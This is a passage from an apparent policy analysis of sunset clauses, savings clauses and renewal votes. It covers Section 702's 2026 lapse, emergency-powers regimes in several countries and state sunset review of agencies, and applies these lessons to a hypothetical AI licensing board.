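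The House passed a three-year renewal of Section 702 on 29 April, by 235 votes to 191. The bill included monthly reviews of the FBI's searches and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, but no warrant requirement. It also included an unrelated ban on the Federal Reserve issuing a digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone.

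By then Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported the program said they would not renew it while he was the choice. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that 19 Republicans voted against it and seven Democrats voted for it. The extension would have passed if eleven opponents had switched sides. Section 702 lapsed the next day, along with the rest of FISA's Title VII, which also covered surveillance of Americans abroad.

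Trump named a permanent nominee, the federal prosecutor Jay Clayton, hours after the House vote. *Senate Democrats Aren't Happy About Trump's Spy Law Ultimatum* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats then thought renewal was on a "glide path". But on 17 June Trump wrote that he would not approve a FISA renewal unless Congress also passed the SAVE America Act, his voter ID and elections bill.

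In less than two weeks, the Senate refused one renewal of Section 702, the House refused another, and the president promised to refuse a third. All three had renewed the program before, and the president had asked for renewal in April. Nobody had the votes to repeal it. If Section 702 had been permanent, it would almost certainly have survived 2026, because nobody could have used a renewal deadline to press the objections to Pulte and the elections bill.

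### Expired, and still collecting

The surveillance continued because Congress had put a *savings clause* in the 2008 act, a provision that keeps some orders, duties or powers in force after the law behind them lapses.

Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the procedures that agencies will follow in the collection, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves them for up to a year. The government then sends directives to communications companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the savings clause keeps any order, authorization or directive in effect until its own expiry date. The court reportedly gave its latest approval in March 2026, three months before the lapse. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants a warrant requirement, calculates that collection can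 continue until 17 March 2027.

Some lawmakers doubted that this would work. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told Roll Call that nobody had tested the theory in court. Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chair, worried that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits and stop cooperating. The text of the clause addresses much of this, since it expressly continues that protection, and the court can still order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses.

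When a temporary predecessor of Section 702 expired in 2008, the surveillance court held that a similar savings clause allowed it to keep enforcing directives issued under that law. WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) put the fine for refusing to comply at $250,000 a day. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told NPR that the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, agreed that the lapse was not a "horrific risk", but thought it irresponsible to run any risk that Congress could remove with a vote.

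Before FISA Section 702 lapsed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the prospect "devastating to our national security", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026). But after the midterm elections, Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal so that companies would not start refusing to comply.

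Clayton's testimony is credible because it weakened his own case for urgency. But it doesn't show that the country can do without Section 702, because the agencies were still using it. That would be tested only once the court's approval ran out. The government would then generally need an individual order for each of its hundreds of thousands of targets, with probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

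By making a lapse harmless, the savings clause also removed the pressure that was supposed to produce a deal. A month after the deadline, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that the House was waiting for the Senate and neither was in a hurry, and gave continued collection as a likely reason.

### Renewal inside another bill

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the Congress that convenes in January 2027, so supporters of Section 702 wanted to renew it before then. Himes, in line to chair the Intelligence Committee, warned that a renewal in the new year would produce "a very different 702". Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Republican Senator Mike Rounds planned to add the renewal to the defense bill, as Congress had done in 2023. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat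 on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Section 702 could be renewed that year only as part of a larger bill, although Senator Dick Durbin doubted that it could pass at all.

Attaching a renewal to a must-pass bill changes the default again. A member who wants a warrant requirement can't vote against the surveillance without also voting against the defense budget. Members who don't fear losing the surveillance power may still vote to renew it because they fear losing the larger bill. This makes renewal easier for supporters to win, but the legislature never holds the separate vote that justified having an expiry date. More than 25 civil liberties groups made this objection in a joint letter on 12 November.

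In early December, almost six months after Section 702 expired, Congress had neither restored it nor decided to do without it, and the agencies were still collecting under it. Negotiators from the two chambers still had the defense bill in mid-November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, reported no decision on whether the bill would include the renewal. The other obvious place for the renewal was a bill to fund the government after 11 December. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) described negotiations over roughly three months of funding, with a dispute about military operations against Iran still open.

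The episode only partly supports Gersen's argument about information, because the renewal fight made people ask for the evidence but gave them no way to get it. When the surveillance court approved the program in March 2026, it also objected to search filters that let analysts read Americans' messages without the required approvals. The government missed its 13 September deadline to declassify that opinion, as Baratta (2026) reported eleven days later in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. The opinion was still secret in December. Congress had received the government's recent compliance reports, but the public had not seen those either.

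### Two lapses with different savings clauses

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" relevant to terrorism and espionage investigations. Congress renewed the section several times, then let it lapse for about a day in 2015 before restoring it in a law that ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Edward Snowden had exposed that collection two years earlier, and a federal appeals court had just ruled it unlawful. The expiry date added to these pressures for reform by forcing Congress to respond by a particular day.

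The section expired again on 15 March 2020. Four days earlier, the House had voted 278–136 to renew it. In May, in a vote scheduled for the 14th (Brookings, *A key intelligence law expires in April*), the Senate passed an amended version by 80 votes to 16. Trump then threatened a veto, House leaders abandoned the vote on the Senate's version, and the bill died. Large majorities in both chambers had voted to keep the power, but the two chambers never passed the same text.

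Here the savings clause had no end date. It let the FBI keep using Section 215 in any investigation that began before the lapse, and for offences that began or occurred before it. An investigation of a terrorist group or a foreign spy service can stay open for many years, and the FBI could seek new orders throughout. For new investigations, the law reverted to a much narrower pre-2001 rule, which covered records from businesses such as hotels, car rental firms and storage companies. The FBI could still use grand jury subpoenas and other tools. The lapse limited the FBI, but people outside the government could not easily tell how much.

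Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 created investigative hearings, in which a judge could compel a person to answer questions about a terrorism offence, and a form of preventive arrest. Both powers would expire in early 2007 unless the House of Commons and the Senate each passed a resolution to extend them. Members could debate the resolution but not amend it, so nobody could trade a vote for an elections bill or a change to the text.

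Canada's House of Commons rejected the extension by 159 votes to 124 in February 2007, and the powers ended on 1 March. The Conservative minority government wanted to keep them, but the Liberals, whose government had created them, voted against the extension. The savings clause only let a court finish a hearing already in progress, so police could not seek a new hearing based on an old investigation.

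Even this lapse lasted only six years. In 2013 Parliament re-enacted both powers, with a new expiry date, in a bill that the House of Commons passed days after the Boston Marathon bombing. In 2019 it repealed investigative hearings. The gap did little visible harm, as authorities had hardly used the hearings before 2007. The episode shows that supporters can restore a lapsed power if they win a new vote. That suits a police power better than a safeguard against a disaster that might happen before the vote.

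### What "expired" has to mean

An expiry date binds a government only if someone has to stop doing something on a day that everyone can identify in advance. Canada's 2001 act met this test. For Section 702, that day would be 17 March 2027, nine months after its official end, if Congress did nothing. Section 215 did not meet the test for old investigations, because their end dates depended on the FBI.

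A legislature also has to consider what the government could use in place of an expired power. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to identify other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. If the Frontier Licensing Board closed, a government might impose the same six months of tests through export controls or defense contracts. The Board's statute could forbid that for a few years after expiry. The ban would make the expiry a more effective limit on the government, but it would also remove the fallback if the statute lapsed by accident.

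The Board would need an unusual kind of savings clause, one that preserved the licence requirement itself for every developer and not just the Board's past decisions. If the clause preserved only existing orders, as the one for Section 702 does, the firms that had applied for licences would remain bound by the licence conditions, while a firm that had never applied could start training without a licence. The clause would then penalize the firms that had cooperated with the Board.

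Suppose the statute expires at the end of year seven and the savings clause keeps the licence requirement for twelve more months. During that time, the Board can enforce existing rules but can't tighten or extend them. Parliament would have a year to correct a lapse caused by a lost vote or an unrelated dispute, and critics would still have a fixed date, the last day of year eight, when the requirement ends for every firm. Legislators would probably come to treat the end of year eight as the real deadline, much as Section 702's supporters in Congress now treat 17 March 2027.

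## What renewal votes did in emergency-powers regimes

Emergency powers are the nearest precedent for a temporary AI safety regime. A government asks for unusual authority because of a danger and promises to give it up when the danger passes. The government or a legislature then has to decide whether the danger has passed. Critics of AI safety regimes fear *normalisation*, in which temporary or emergency powers become permanent ordinary law, as has happened many times with emergency powers.

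A renewal requirement sets who must agree to continue the powers, how often, on what information and by what majority. Countries have combined these rules in very different ways.

| Regime | Start | Who renews, and how often | Renewals | Any refusal | How it ended, or where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency over Iran | November 1979 | President, yearly | 46 by November 2025 | None | Continued in November 2025 for another year |
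| British Prevention of Terrorism Acts | November 1974 | Parliament, every six months, then yearly | More than 20, plus three re-enactments | None | Permanent Terrorism Act 2000 |
| French state of emergency | November 2015 | Parliament, every two to seven months | 6 | None | Ended November 2017; main powers permanent in ordinary law by 2021 |
| El Salvador's state of exception | March 2022 | Legislative Assembly, every 30 days | 57 | None | In force until at least 26 December 2026 |
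| Australian compulsory questioning by the security service | 2003 | Parliament, at intervals of up to ten years | At least 5 | None for questioning; Parliament dropped the detention power in 2020 | Extended in 2025 to March 2027 |
| British 28-day detention before charge | 2006 | Parliament, yearly | 4 | Ministers did not ask again | Lapsed January 2011 |
| British Coronavirus Act | March 2020 | House of Commons, every six months, within a two-year limit | 3 votes | None | Most temporary powers expired by March 2022 |
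| US COVID-19 emergency | March 2020 | President, yearly | 3 | Congress ended it by law | Ended April 2023 |

No legislature in these cases voted down a renewal. Canada's House of Commons did so in 2007, but that is rare.

### Presidents who renew their own emergencies

In the early 1970s a special US Senate committee began studying the effects of ending the only national emergency then known to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950. The committee found that four were in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A declaration under the act unlocks powers scattered across other statutes and ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Every six months, each chamber must also "meet to consider a vote" on ending it.

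The president holds the emergency powers and also decides each year whether to renew them. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran during the 1979 hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little 2025). A separate emergency over Iran dates from 1995, and the White House (2026) continued it in March with a short notice describing Iran's regional aggression and support for terrorist groups as an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The president doesn't have to show that the original threat persists or get anyone else's approval for the renewal.

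Congress soon stopped doing its part, which was to consider every six months whether to vote on ending each emergency. When the House debated the bill in 1975, Representative Romano Mazzoli had said that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with emergencies. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered the Iran emergency twice in 1980 and wrote to the president that ending it was not warranted. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting until 2005. In practice, both chambers have treated the requirement as allowing a vote if someone proposes one.

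The act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature if both chambers passed a resolution by simple majority. In 1983 the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha*, a case about a vote by the House of Representatives alone to overrule immigration officials, who had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed his student visa. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) explains that the Court considered a vote that changes people's legal rights to be legislation, which must pass both chambers and go to the president. Congress amended the emergencies act to match in 1985, and since then the president has been able to veto a resolution ending his own emergency.

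The change decided the outcome in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's attempt to override him got 248 votes when it needed 286. Six months later both chambers voted to end the emergency again, Trump vetoed that resolution too, and the Senate fell short. Under the 1976 rule, the first pair of votes would have been enough. (Some members may have voted more freely because they expected the veto.)

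*Chadha* also shows the risk of granting a power in return for a limit, because courts that struck down legislative vetoes generally left the underlying powers in place. Justice Rehnquist argued in dissent that Congress would never have granted the power in Chadha's case without the veto, so the power should be struck down too. A statute for the Frontier Licensing Board could say that the Board's powers end if a court strikes down the provision for ending them. An ordinary expiry date avoids this problem because it takes effect without a vote that a court could invalidate.

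By February 2025 members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and one had become law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it himself. Some resolutions failed for procedural reasons. The Senate voted twice in 2022 to end the COVID-19 emergency, but the House had switched off the National Emergencies Act's fast-track rules and never took up the question. Congress also agrees with many of the emergencies. In July 2023 the House rejected resolutions to end five emergencies that support sanctions, including those on Libya, Yemen and Syria, each by more than 350 votes.

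Reformers want emergencies to end unless Congress votes to continue them. A 2019 Senate bill would have required Congress to approve the renewal of an emergency, and the committee reported it with support from both parties. But the Federation of American Scientists (2019) pointed out that the bill exempted emergencies declared under the main sanctions statute, which made up 31 of the 34 then in force. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026) would end an emergency unless the president renews it by executive order and a law approving the renewal takes effect. Under that rule, the 2019 majorities against the border emergency would have been more than enough to end it, because either chamber could have done so by refusing to approve the renewal.

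### Fifty-seven votes in El Salvador

El Salvador has one of the strictest timetables for renewing emergency powers. Article 30 of its constitution limits a suspension of rights to 30 days. The suspension can continue for another 30 only if the circumstances that prompted it persist and there is a new decree. Without a new decree, the rights return automatically. Infobae's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba nueva prórroga del Régimen de Excepción en El Salvador* (2026) quotes a ruling by the country's constitutional court that Article 30 does not limit the number of extensions.

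El Salvador's Assembly suspended several rights on 27 March 2022, after a surge of killings that the government blamed on gangs. It approved the 57th extension on 24 November 2026 by 57 votes to one, as reported in Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026). The constitution requires the votes of three quarters of all deputies for the most serious suspensions, those affecting legal defense and the time limit on detention. That is 45 of 60 votes, and President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies have 12 more than that.

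The monthly vote has become a formality. The majority waived the usual procedure for the 56th extension, so no committee discussed it, according to Diario Co Latino's *Nuevas Ideas prórroga régimen de excepción un mes más* (2026). The majority waived the procedure again in November. The government now justifies the extensions with reasons far removed from the killings of 2022. Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026) lists gangs' use of encrypted messages, their extortion, and their attempts to recruit minors and form youth groups with gang symbols and rituals.

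Supporters also cite the fall in killings as a reason for renewal. A deputy defended the June extension by pointing to a rate of 1.3 homicides per 100,000 people. If killings had risen, the government would have had an even stronger case. As with the safety board described earlier that has no disasters on its record, supporters can use both success and failure to justify renewal. Requiring the original circumstances to persist does little to prevent this when the body applying the requirement can describe those circumstances as broadly as it likes.

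But the extensions are popular. Infobae's *El Salvador extiende el régimen de excepción por 30 días más* (2026) describes a university poll in which 68.9 percent of Salvadorans wanted them to continue. A renewal vote tests whether a majority still wants the powers, and in El Salvador a majority appears to. The harm falls mostly on people outside that majority. The government counts more than 93,000 arrests and about 12,500 convictions, and the legal aid group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario counts at least 580 deaths in state custody.

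Emergency powers usually burden people who are few, unpopular or foreign, such as terrorism suspects and sanctioned governments. An AI safety regime would burden some of the richest companies in the world, which can hire lobbyists before every vote, so renewing the Board would be harder than renewing a counterterrorism law. The history of emergency powers shows what legislators do when nobody powerful objects, so it is probably a poor guide to how often an AI safety regime would lapse.

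### What legislators learn before they vote

Parliament passed Britain's first Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The act let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. It expired after six months unless Parliament renewed it, and its 1976 successor expired after a year. To renew either act, ministers laid an order before Parliament, which members could accept or reject but not amend.

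An order that nobody can amend prevents the kind of bargaining that happened over Section 702. It also makes a member who dislikes one power choose between keeping all of them and losing all of them. In 1983 Earl Jellicoe, reviewing the act for the government, recommended dropping "Temporary Provisions" from its title. Labour voted against renewal for much of the 1980s and early 1990s, but after it won power in 1997, its ministers renewed the act and then replaced it with a permanent one.

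The House of Commons faced the same kind of choice in September 2020, at the first six-monthly vote on the Coronavirus Act. It debated dozens of separate powers for 90 minutes, then voted 330 to 24 to keep them. But ministers did promise critics in the governing party votes on future significant national restrictions, wherever possible before those took effect. The promise was not part of the act, and the Commons could probably have extracted it at any time when the government feared a rebellion, but the deadline gave the rebels a date to organize around.

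Renewal intervals can also be too long. In 2003 Australia's parliament let its domestic security service, ASIO, compel people to answer questions about terrorism and detain some of them for up to a week. The law was due to expire after three years, but in 2006 Parliament extended it for ten. Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams, in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), criticized such long terms and argued for tying expiry dates to proper reviews. A parliament that votes every month, like El Salvador's, learns almost nothing new between votes, but a ten-year interval may leave a mistake in place for most of a decade. Because the Board's subject changes quickly, two or three years would be easier to defend than either, provided that a report from outside the Board arrives some months before the vote.

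Scholars disagree about whether expiry dates improve counterterrorism law. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that they make it worse. In Berman's account, legislators who have doubts about a harsh bill vote for it because it is temporary, and later Congresses renew it without correcting it, partly because the president dominates counterterrorism policy.

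Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, takes the opposite view, arguing that expiry dates restore some of the power Congress loses to the president. His test cases are the 2001 and 2002 authorizations to use military force, which Congress passed without expiry dates. Presidents relied on them for many years, and he thinks a sunset would almost certainly have produced a narrower counterterrorism authorization over time.

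If Congress would have rejected a permanent version of the law, Berman is right that the expiry date caused the harm. If it would have passed a permanent version anyway, as seems likely in the weeks after a major attack, the expiry date does no harm and gives critics another chance. Berman's argument implies that an expiry date helps to get a law enacted and seldom ends it, which may encourage supporters of an AI safety regime and should worry its critics.

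### Renewals that changed the powers

Legislatures can change a power when they renew it. The Patriot Act's 2015 expiry deadline helped end bulk collection of phone records. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that without the deadline, Congress might have debated the program for longer and left it alone. But Congress extended the expiring parts of the act unchanged in 2010 and 2011, so Human Rights First, an advocacy group, overstates the record when it claims that Congress refined its main post-2001 surveillance laws at every expiry date.

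France gives the clearest example of a legislature removing an emergency power at one renewal and restoring it at the next. The government declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015. Only Parliament could extend it beyond 12 days. The National Assembly voted 551 to 6 for the first extension, of three months. The emergency let prefects, the government's local representatives, order house searches without a judge's warrant. Parliament left that search power out of the third extension, in May 2016.

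On 14 July President François Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week Parliament had extended the emergency for six months, by 489 votes to 26 in the Assembly, and restored the searches. The short interval had made the May reduction possible, but it also put the next vote within days of an attack. If a licensed AI system caused a serious accident shortly before a vote to renew the Board, members might give the Board powers they would have refused a month earlier.

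El Salvador's Assembly reduced the number of suspended groups of rights from four to three (Infobae, *Asamblea de El Salvador prorrogó por 55ª vez el régimen de excepción*, 2026). It restored full freedom of association but left suspended the rights that matter most to someone under arrest, including the ordinary 72-hour limit on detention before seeing a judge.

In 2020 Australia's parliament abolished the power of ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, to detain people for questioning. ASIO had never used the power, and the country's independent reviewer of security laws had recommended abolishing it in 2012. The same act extended ASIO's separate power of compulsory questioning to espionage and foreign interference and, for terrorism, lowered the minimum age for questioning from 16 to 14. In 2025 the government proposed removing the expiry date on the questioning power.

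Amendments at renewal are therefore a poor measure of whether an expiry date restrains anyone. A better test is which powers the legislature dropped, whether officials were using them, and what it added. By that test, the French change of May 2016 was a real limit for two months, and the end of American bulk collection was a lasting one. Abolishing a detention power that nobody had used barely restricted the Australian government.

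### From emergency to ordinary law

A state of emergency can end on schedule while most of its powers continue. France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a new law put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Prefects could still close places of worship, confine suspects to a municipality and search homes, though searches now needed a judge's permission. Parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them to July 2021 and made them permanent that month. At each stage, members could say they were keeping something less severe than what came before.

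Britain took longer. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights found detention without prompt access to a judge unlawful, but the government opted out of the relevant obligation instead of changing the rule. Parliament then renewed the powers more than ten times without correcting it. It required a judge to approve longer detention before charge only when it rewrote the whole law as the Terrorism Act 2000. But that Act also made most of the temporary powers permanent and applied them to all terrorism, whereas the earlier acts had dealt with Irish and international groups.

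Normalisation therefore has some merit. A permanent statute usually gets a fuller debate, with amendments, than a renewal order does, and people can plan around it. In the Salvadoran poll, about 28 percent thought it was time for permanent alternatives, such as better investigation and community policing. For the Board, the equivalent would be a temporary licensing rule that Parliament later replaces with a permanent law based on several years of test results. Critics could reasonably object if the permanent version had never been open to a vote that the Board might lose.

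A government may also keep the policy by finding another legal basis. During the pandemic, ministers made most of England's lockdown rules under a public health act of 1984, which has no expiry date. The Coronavirus Act, which had a two-year limit and six-monthly renewal votes, mostly covered other matters. Some MPs voted against renewing it to protest against lockdowns, but ending the Act would have left most of the lockdown rules in force.

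The United States also used emergency powers to extend its export controls, which now cover advanced AI chips. The Export Administration Act had an expiry date, and whenever Congress let it lapse, the president declared an emergency and kept the controls running. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists six emergencies titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". After the 2001 lapse, the controls ran under emergency powers for 17 years, until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. The emergency declared in 2001 was still in effect in 2025.

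### Emergencies and democratic decline

Critics of emergency powers fear democratic erosion as well as outdated laws. In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their revised edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), argues that emergencies suit leaders who want to weaken democratic institutions while appearing to respect the constitution.

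The 59 percent is a relative figure. If a country's chance of democratic decline were 5 percent in a normal year, it would be about 8 percent in an emergency year. The crises themselves probably account for some of the difference, since a war or an insurgency can lead to an emergency and also damage a democracy in other ways. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which may both be a symptom of a serious illness and speed it up. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively finds that terrorism is more likely to lead to democratic decline through the growth of a repressive state apparatus or the rise of populist politics than through emergency powers.

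In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report that nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency rules. They found that, allowing for the severity of each disaster, more people died in natural disasters in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power. They had expected the opposite. Their preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The result gives some reason to doubt that broader powers provide more protection, though earthquakes are a poor guide to dangers that a regulator hopes to prevent altogether.

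None of these results isolates the effect of a renewal vote, which would require comparing similar emergencies under different rules for extending them. *Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney, 2019) introduced a dataset that would help, covering the formal emergency rules of all democracies from 1800 to 2012. For now, the claim that renewal requirements restrain governments rests mainly on case histories.

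### The emergencies that ended

Case histories are biased toward emergencies that lasted for decades, because those become famous. The Brennan Center's list can be used to check for this bias, at least for the United States, because it includes every emergency declared under the 1976 act. By 24 June 2026 there had been 91. Presidents had revoked 32, Congress had ended one, and five had expired, or appear to have, because nobody renewed them. That leaves about 50 in force, which is consistent with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which said that more than half still were.

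The older emergencies are the fairer test, since recent ones have had little time to end. Presidents declared 28 before 2000, and only six of those remain in force. Some ended only in name, as when a broader emergency over weapons of mass destruction replaced two narrower ones in 1994. Others really ended, such as those over Panama in 1990, South Africa in 1991 and Haiti in 1994. Contrary to widespread belief, emergencies do end, even in a system where presidents renew their own powers and Congress rarely reviews them.

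Those three emergencies supported sanctions, and they ended after the foreign government had fallen or changed course, when it was clear to everyone that the aim had been met. Where the aim is vaguer, an emergency can continue after its main measures end. President Obama ended the principal protections for an Iraqi development fund in 2014 but kept the underlying emergency, which other sanctions also relied on, and presidents have renewed it every year since. In February 2026 President Trump ended certain tariffs that he had imposed under an emergency over the trade deficit, but he renewed the emergency a month later.

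The pandemic powers fit this pattern. By early 2022 most British adults were vaccinated and deaths were far below their peak, so ministers had little to gain from keeping the Coronavirus Act. They had already let some of its powers expire early. The Act's two-year limit probably helped end it, because keeping it would have meant asking Parliament for an extension that few people wanted.

Britain's 28-day limit on detention before charge lapsed in January 2011, although ministers still considered the threat from terrorism serious. Parliament had doubled the limit from 14 days in 2006, on condition that it renew the longer period every year. A new coalition government extended it for six months in 2010, reviewed it, and then let it expire. Ministers had campaigned on civil liberties, and they could end the power by doing nothing. An expiry date is most useful to critics after an election brings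 in people who didn't create the power and have no need to defend it.

Another British law, passed in 2001, let the government indefinitely detain foreign terrorism suspects it could not deport. Parliament renewed this power in 2003 and 2004. In December 2004 the country's highest court ruled by eight to one that it violated human rights, so the government replaced it the following March with restrictions on suspects' movements. India's main antiterrorism law lapsed in 1995, after several renewals and widespread complaints of abuse. India's Parliament passed a new one in 2002, repealed it two years later, and moved many of its provisions into a permanent statute.

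When the British government let the 28-day limit lapse, it drafted bills that would restore the longer period for three months and kept them ready for Parliament to pass in an emergency. The Board's supporters could likewise ask for a restoration bill with agreed wording, published before the expiry date. Such a bill would work against a danger that builds up over months, as a training run does, but only if Parliament learned of the danger early enough to vote.

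## Sunset review of agencies and regulations

American states have put expiry dates on routine public bodies, such as the boards that license nurses and dentists. A board that licensed AI developers would be more like these boards than like an emergency decree. In a procedure called sunset review, someone outside the agency studies it and recommends what to do before the legislature decides whether to renew it. Votes on emergency powers often lack this step.

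### How a review works

Before an agency's expiry date, the legislature's staff or the state's auditors usually review it. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) describes the usual steps. The reviewers collect data and make a quick check, then examine the agency's work in full. They interview its board, its staff and members of the profession it regulates, and read its financial audits, licensing data and complaint records. Legislative committees then consider the report.

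After a sunset review, the legislature can renew the agency unchanged, renew it with changes, merge it into another body, or let it end. Maryland chose a merger after reviewing its State Board of Electrologists, which regulated people who remove hair with electric needles. The reviewers wanted regulation to continue, but the board had too few licensees to justify its independence. Maryland abolished it and gave its work to a new committee under the nursing board. A count of abolished agencies would include this board, although the state never stopped regulating electrologists.

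### Spread and retreat

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. By 1981, 36 states had one, according to Daniels in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*. Nineteen of them adopted theirs in 1977, including Utah, whose AI law now has an expiry date. Most followed a model law written by the campaign group Common Cause.

The early adopters of sunset review tended to be states that were slow to take up other new policies. Daniels suggests that states with highly professional legislatures needed less help overseeing their agencies. Weaker legislatures had more to gain from sunset review but fewer people to carry it out.

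Kearney's *Sunset* (1990) reports a survey from 1988 and 1989, which found that the states that had adopted sunset laws had closed more than 325 bodies, or about nine per state. A Common Cause survey had counted 271 by 1982, so most of the closures seem to have come in the first six years. Florida had closed 90 agencies under its law and created 104 new ones. Kearney considered the changes to surviving agencies more important than the closures.

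By then, twelve states had suspended or repealed their sunset laws. Some had closed many agencies under those laws, including Illinois, which closed 50, and Arkansas, which closed 28. Kearney found that all twelve except Illinois had legislatures poorly equipped for the work, with part-time members and few professional staff. South Carolina gave up sunset review in 1998 after finding that its reviews cost far more than the closures brought in. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) cites a 2001 survey in which 32 of the 45 states that replied had adopted sunset review at some point, and half of those had dropped it.

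Colorado kept its sunset law. March (1982), in *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976-1981*, describes the law's first five years as trial and error but concludes that the reviews eventually became cost-effective.

Baugus and Bose collected newer results from eleven states, covering 505 reviews between 2005 and 2014. The states let 104 (21 percent) of the boards or laws expire. Ohio accounted for 79 of the 104, because it reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. The other ten states let about 11 percent expire. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware let none expire in a combined 48 reviews.

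### Texas

Texas set up its Sunset Advisory Commission in 1977, and the commission typically reviews each agency every twelve years. The agency first evaluates itself, and the commission's staff then assess its performance, its costs and whether the state needs it (Knee Regulatory Research Center, *There Goes the Sun*, 2026). After public hearings, the commission sends its recommendations to the legislature. If no renewal bill passes, the agency closes.

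The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission reviews a limited number of agencies at a time. It carried out 24 reviews in the two years before the 2017 session (*Sunset Report to the 85th Legislature*, 2017) and 13 in 2024 and 2025.

Few sunset reviews end in abolition. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. They led Texas to abolish 42 agencies and programs outright (7 percent) and another 54 (9 percent) whose functions it transferred or merged. The other 84 percent of reviews left the agency in place. The commission had counted 37 outright abolitions by about 2015, so there have been only five since then.

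Most of the effect of sunset review must therefore come from changes to agencies that survive. The renewal bill lets the legislature rewrite an agency's duties, board and procedures. This is an advantage over the British and Canadian renewal votes on counterterrorism powers, which allowed no amendments. The commission reports that a high proportion of its recommendations become law, but that figure counts a new complaints procedure the same as a new mission.

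The commission credits its reviews with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, or $17 for every dollar spent on it since 1985. These figures rest on forecasts of what each bill would save, and the commission has an obvious interest in high figures. The claimed return has fallen. A Nevada study cited by Baugus and Bose put it at $27 per dollar for the 27 years to 2009, and the commission's figure around 2015 was about $25. The periods differ slightly, but a drop this large in a cumulative figure suggests that recent reviews have saved much less than early ones.

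In 2009 the Texas legislature failed to pass the bill renewing the Department of Transportation, and the Texas Comptroller recounts that lawmakers had to return for a short special session to keep the department open. Nobody seriously expected Texas to do without a highway department, so the threat of closure had little force. It probably has more force against a small board with few supporters. *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* (1997) suggests that agencies with influence and support from the people they serve can easily resist change. The Frontier Licensing Board could be in either position, depending on whether the largest developers had come to value their licences.

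### Agencies that end without a sunset

The closure rate under sunset review is hard to interpret without knowing how often agencies close anyway. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976) compared the agencies in US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15 percent, had disappeared. This supports the common belief that government bodies almost never disappear.

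Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found nearly the opposite. Of the 426 federal agencies he followed, all created from 1946 onward, 251 (59 percent) had ended by the close of 1997, although his article gives the figure as 62 percent.

| Study | Agencies followed | Ended |
|---|---|---|
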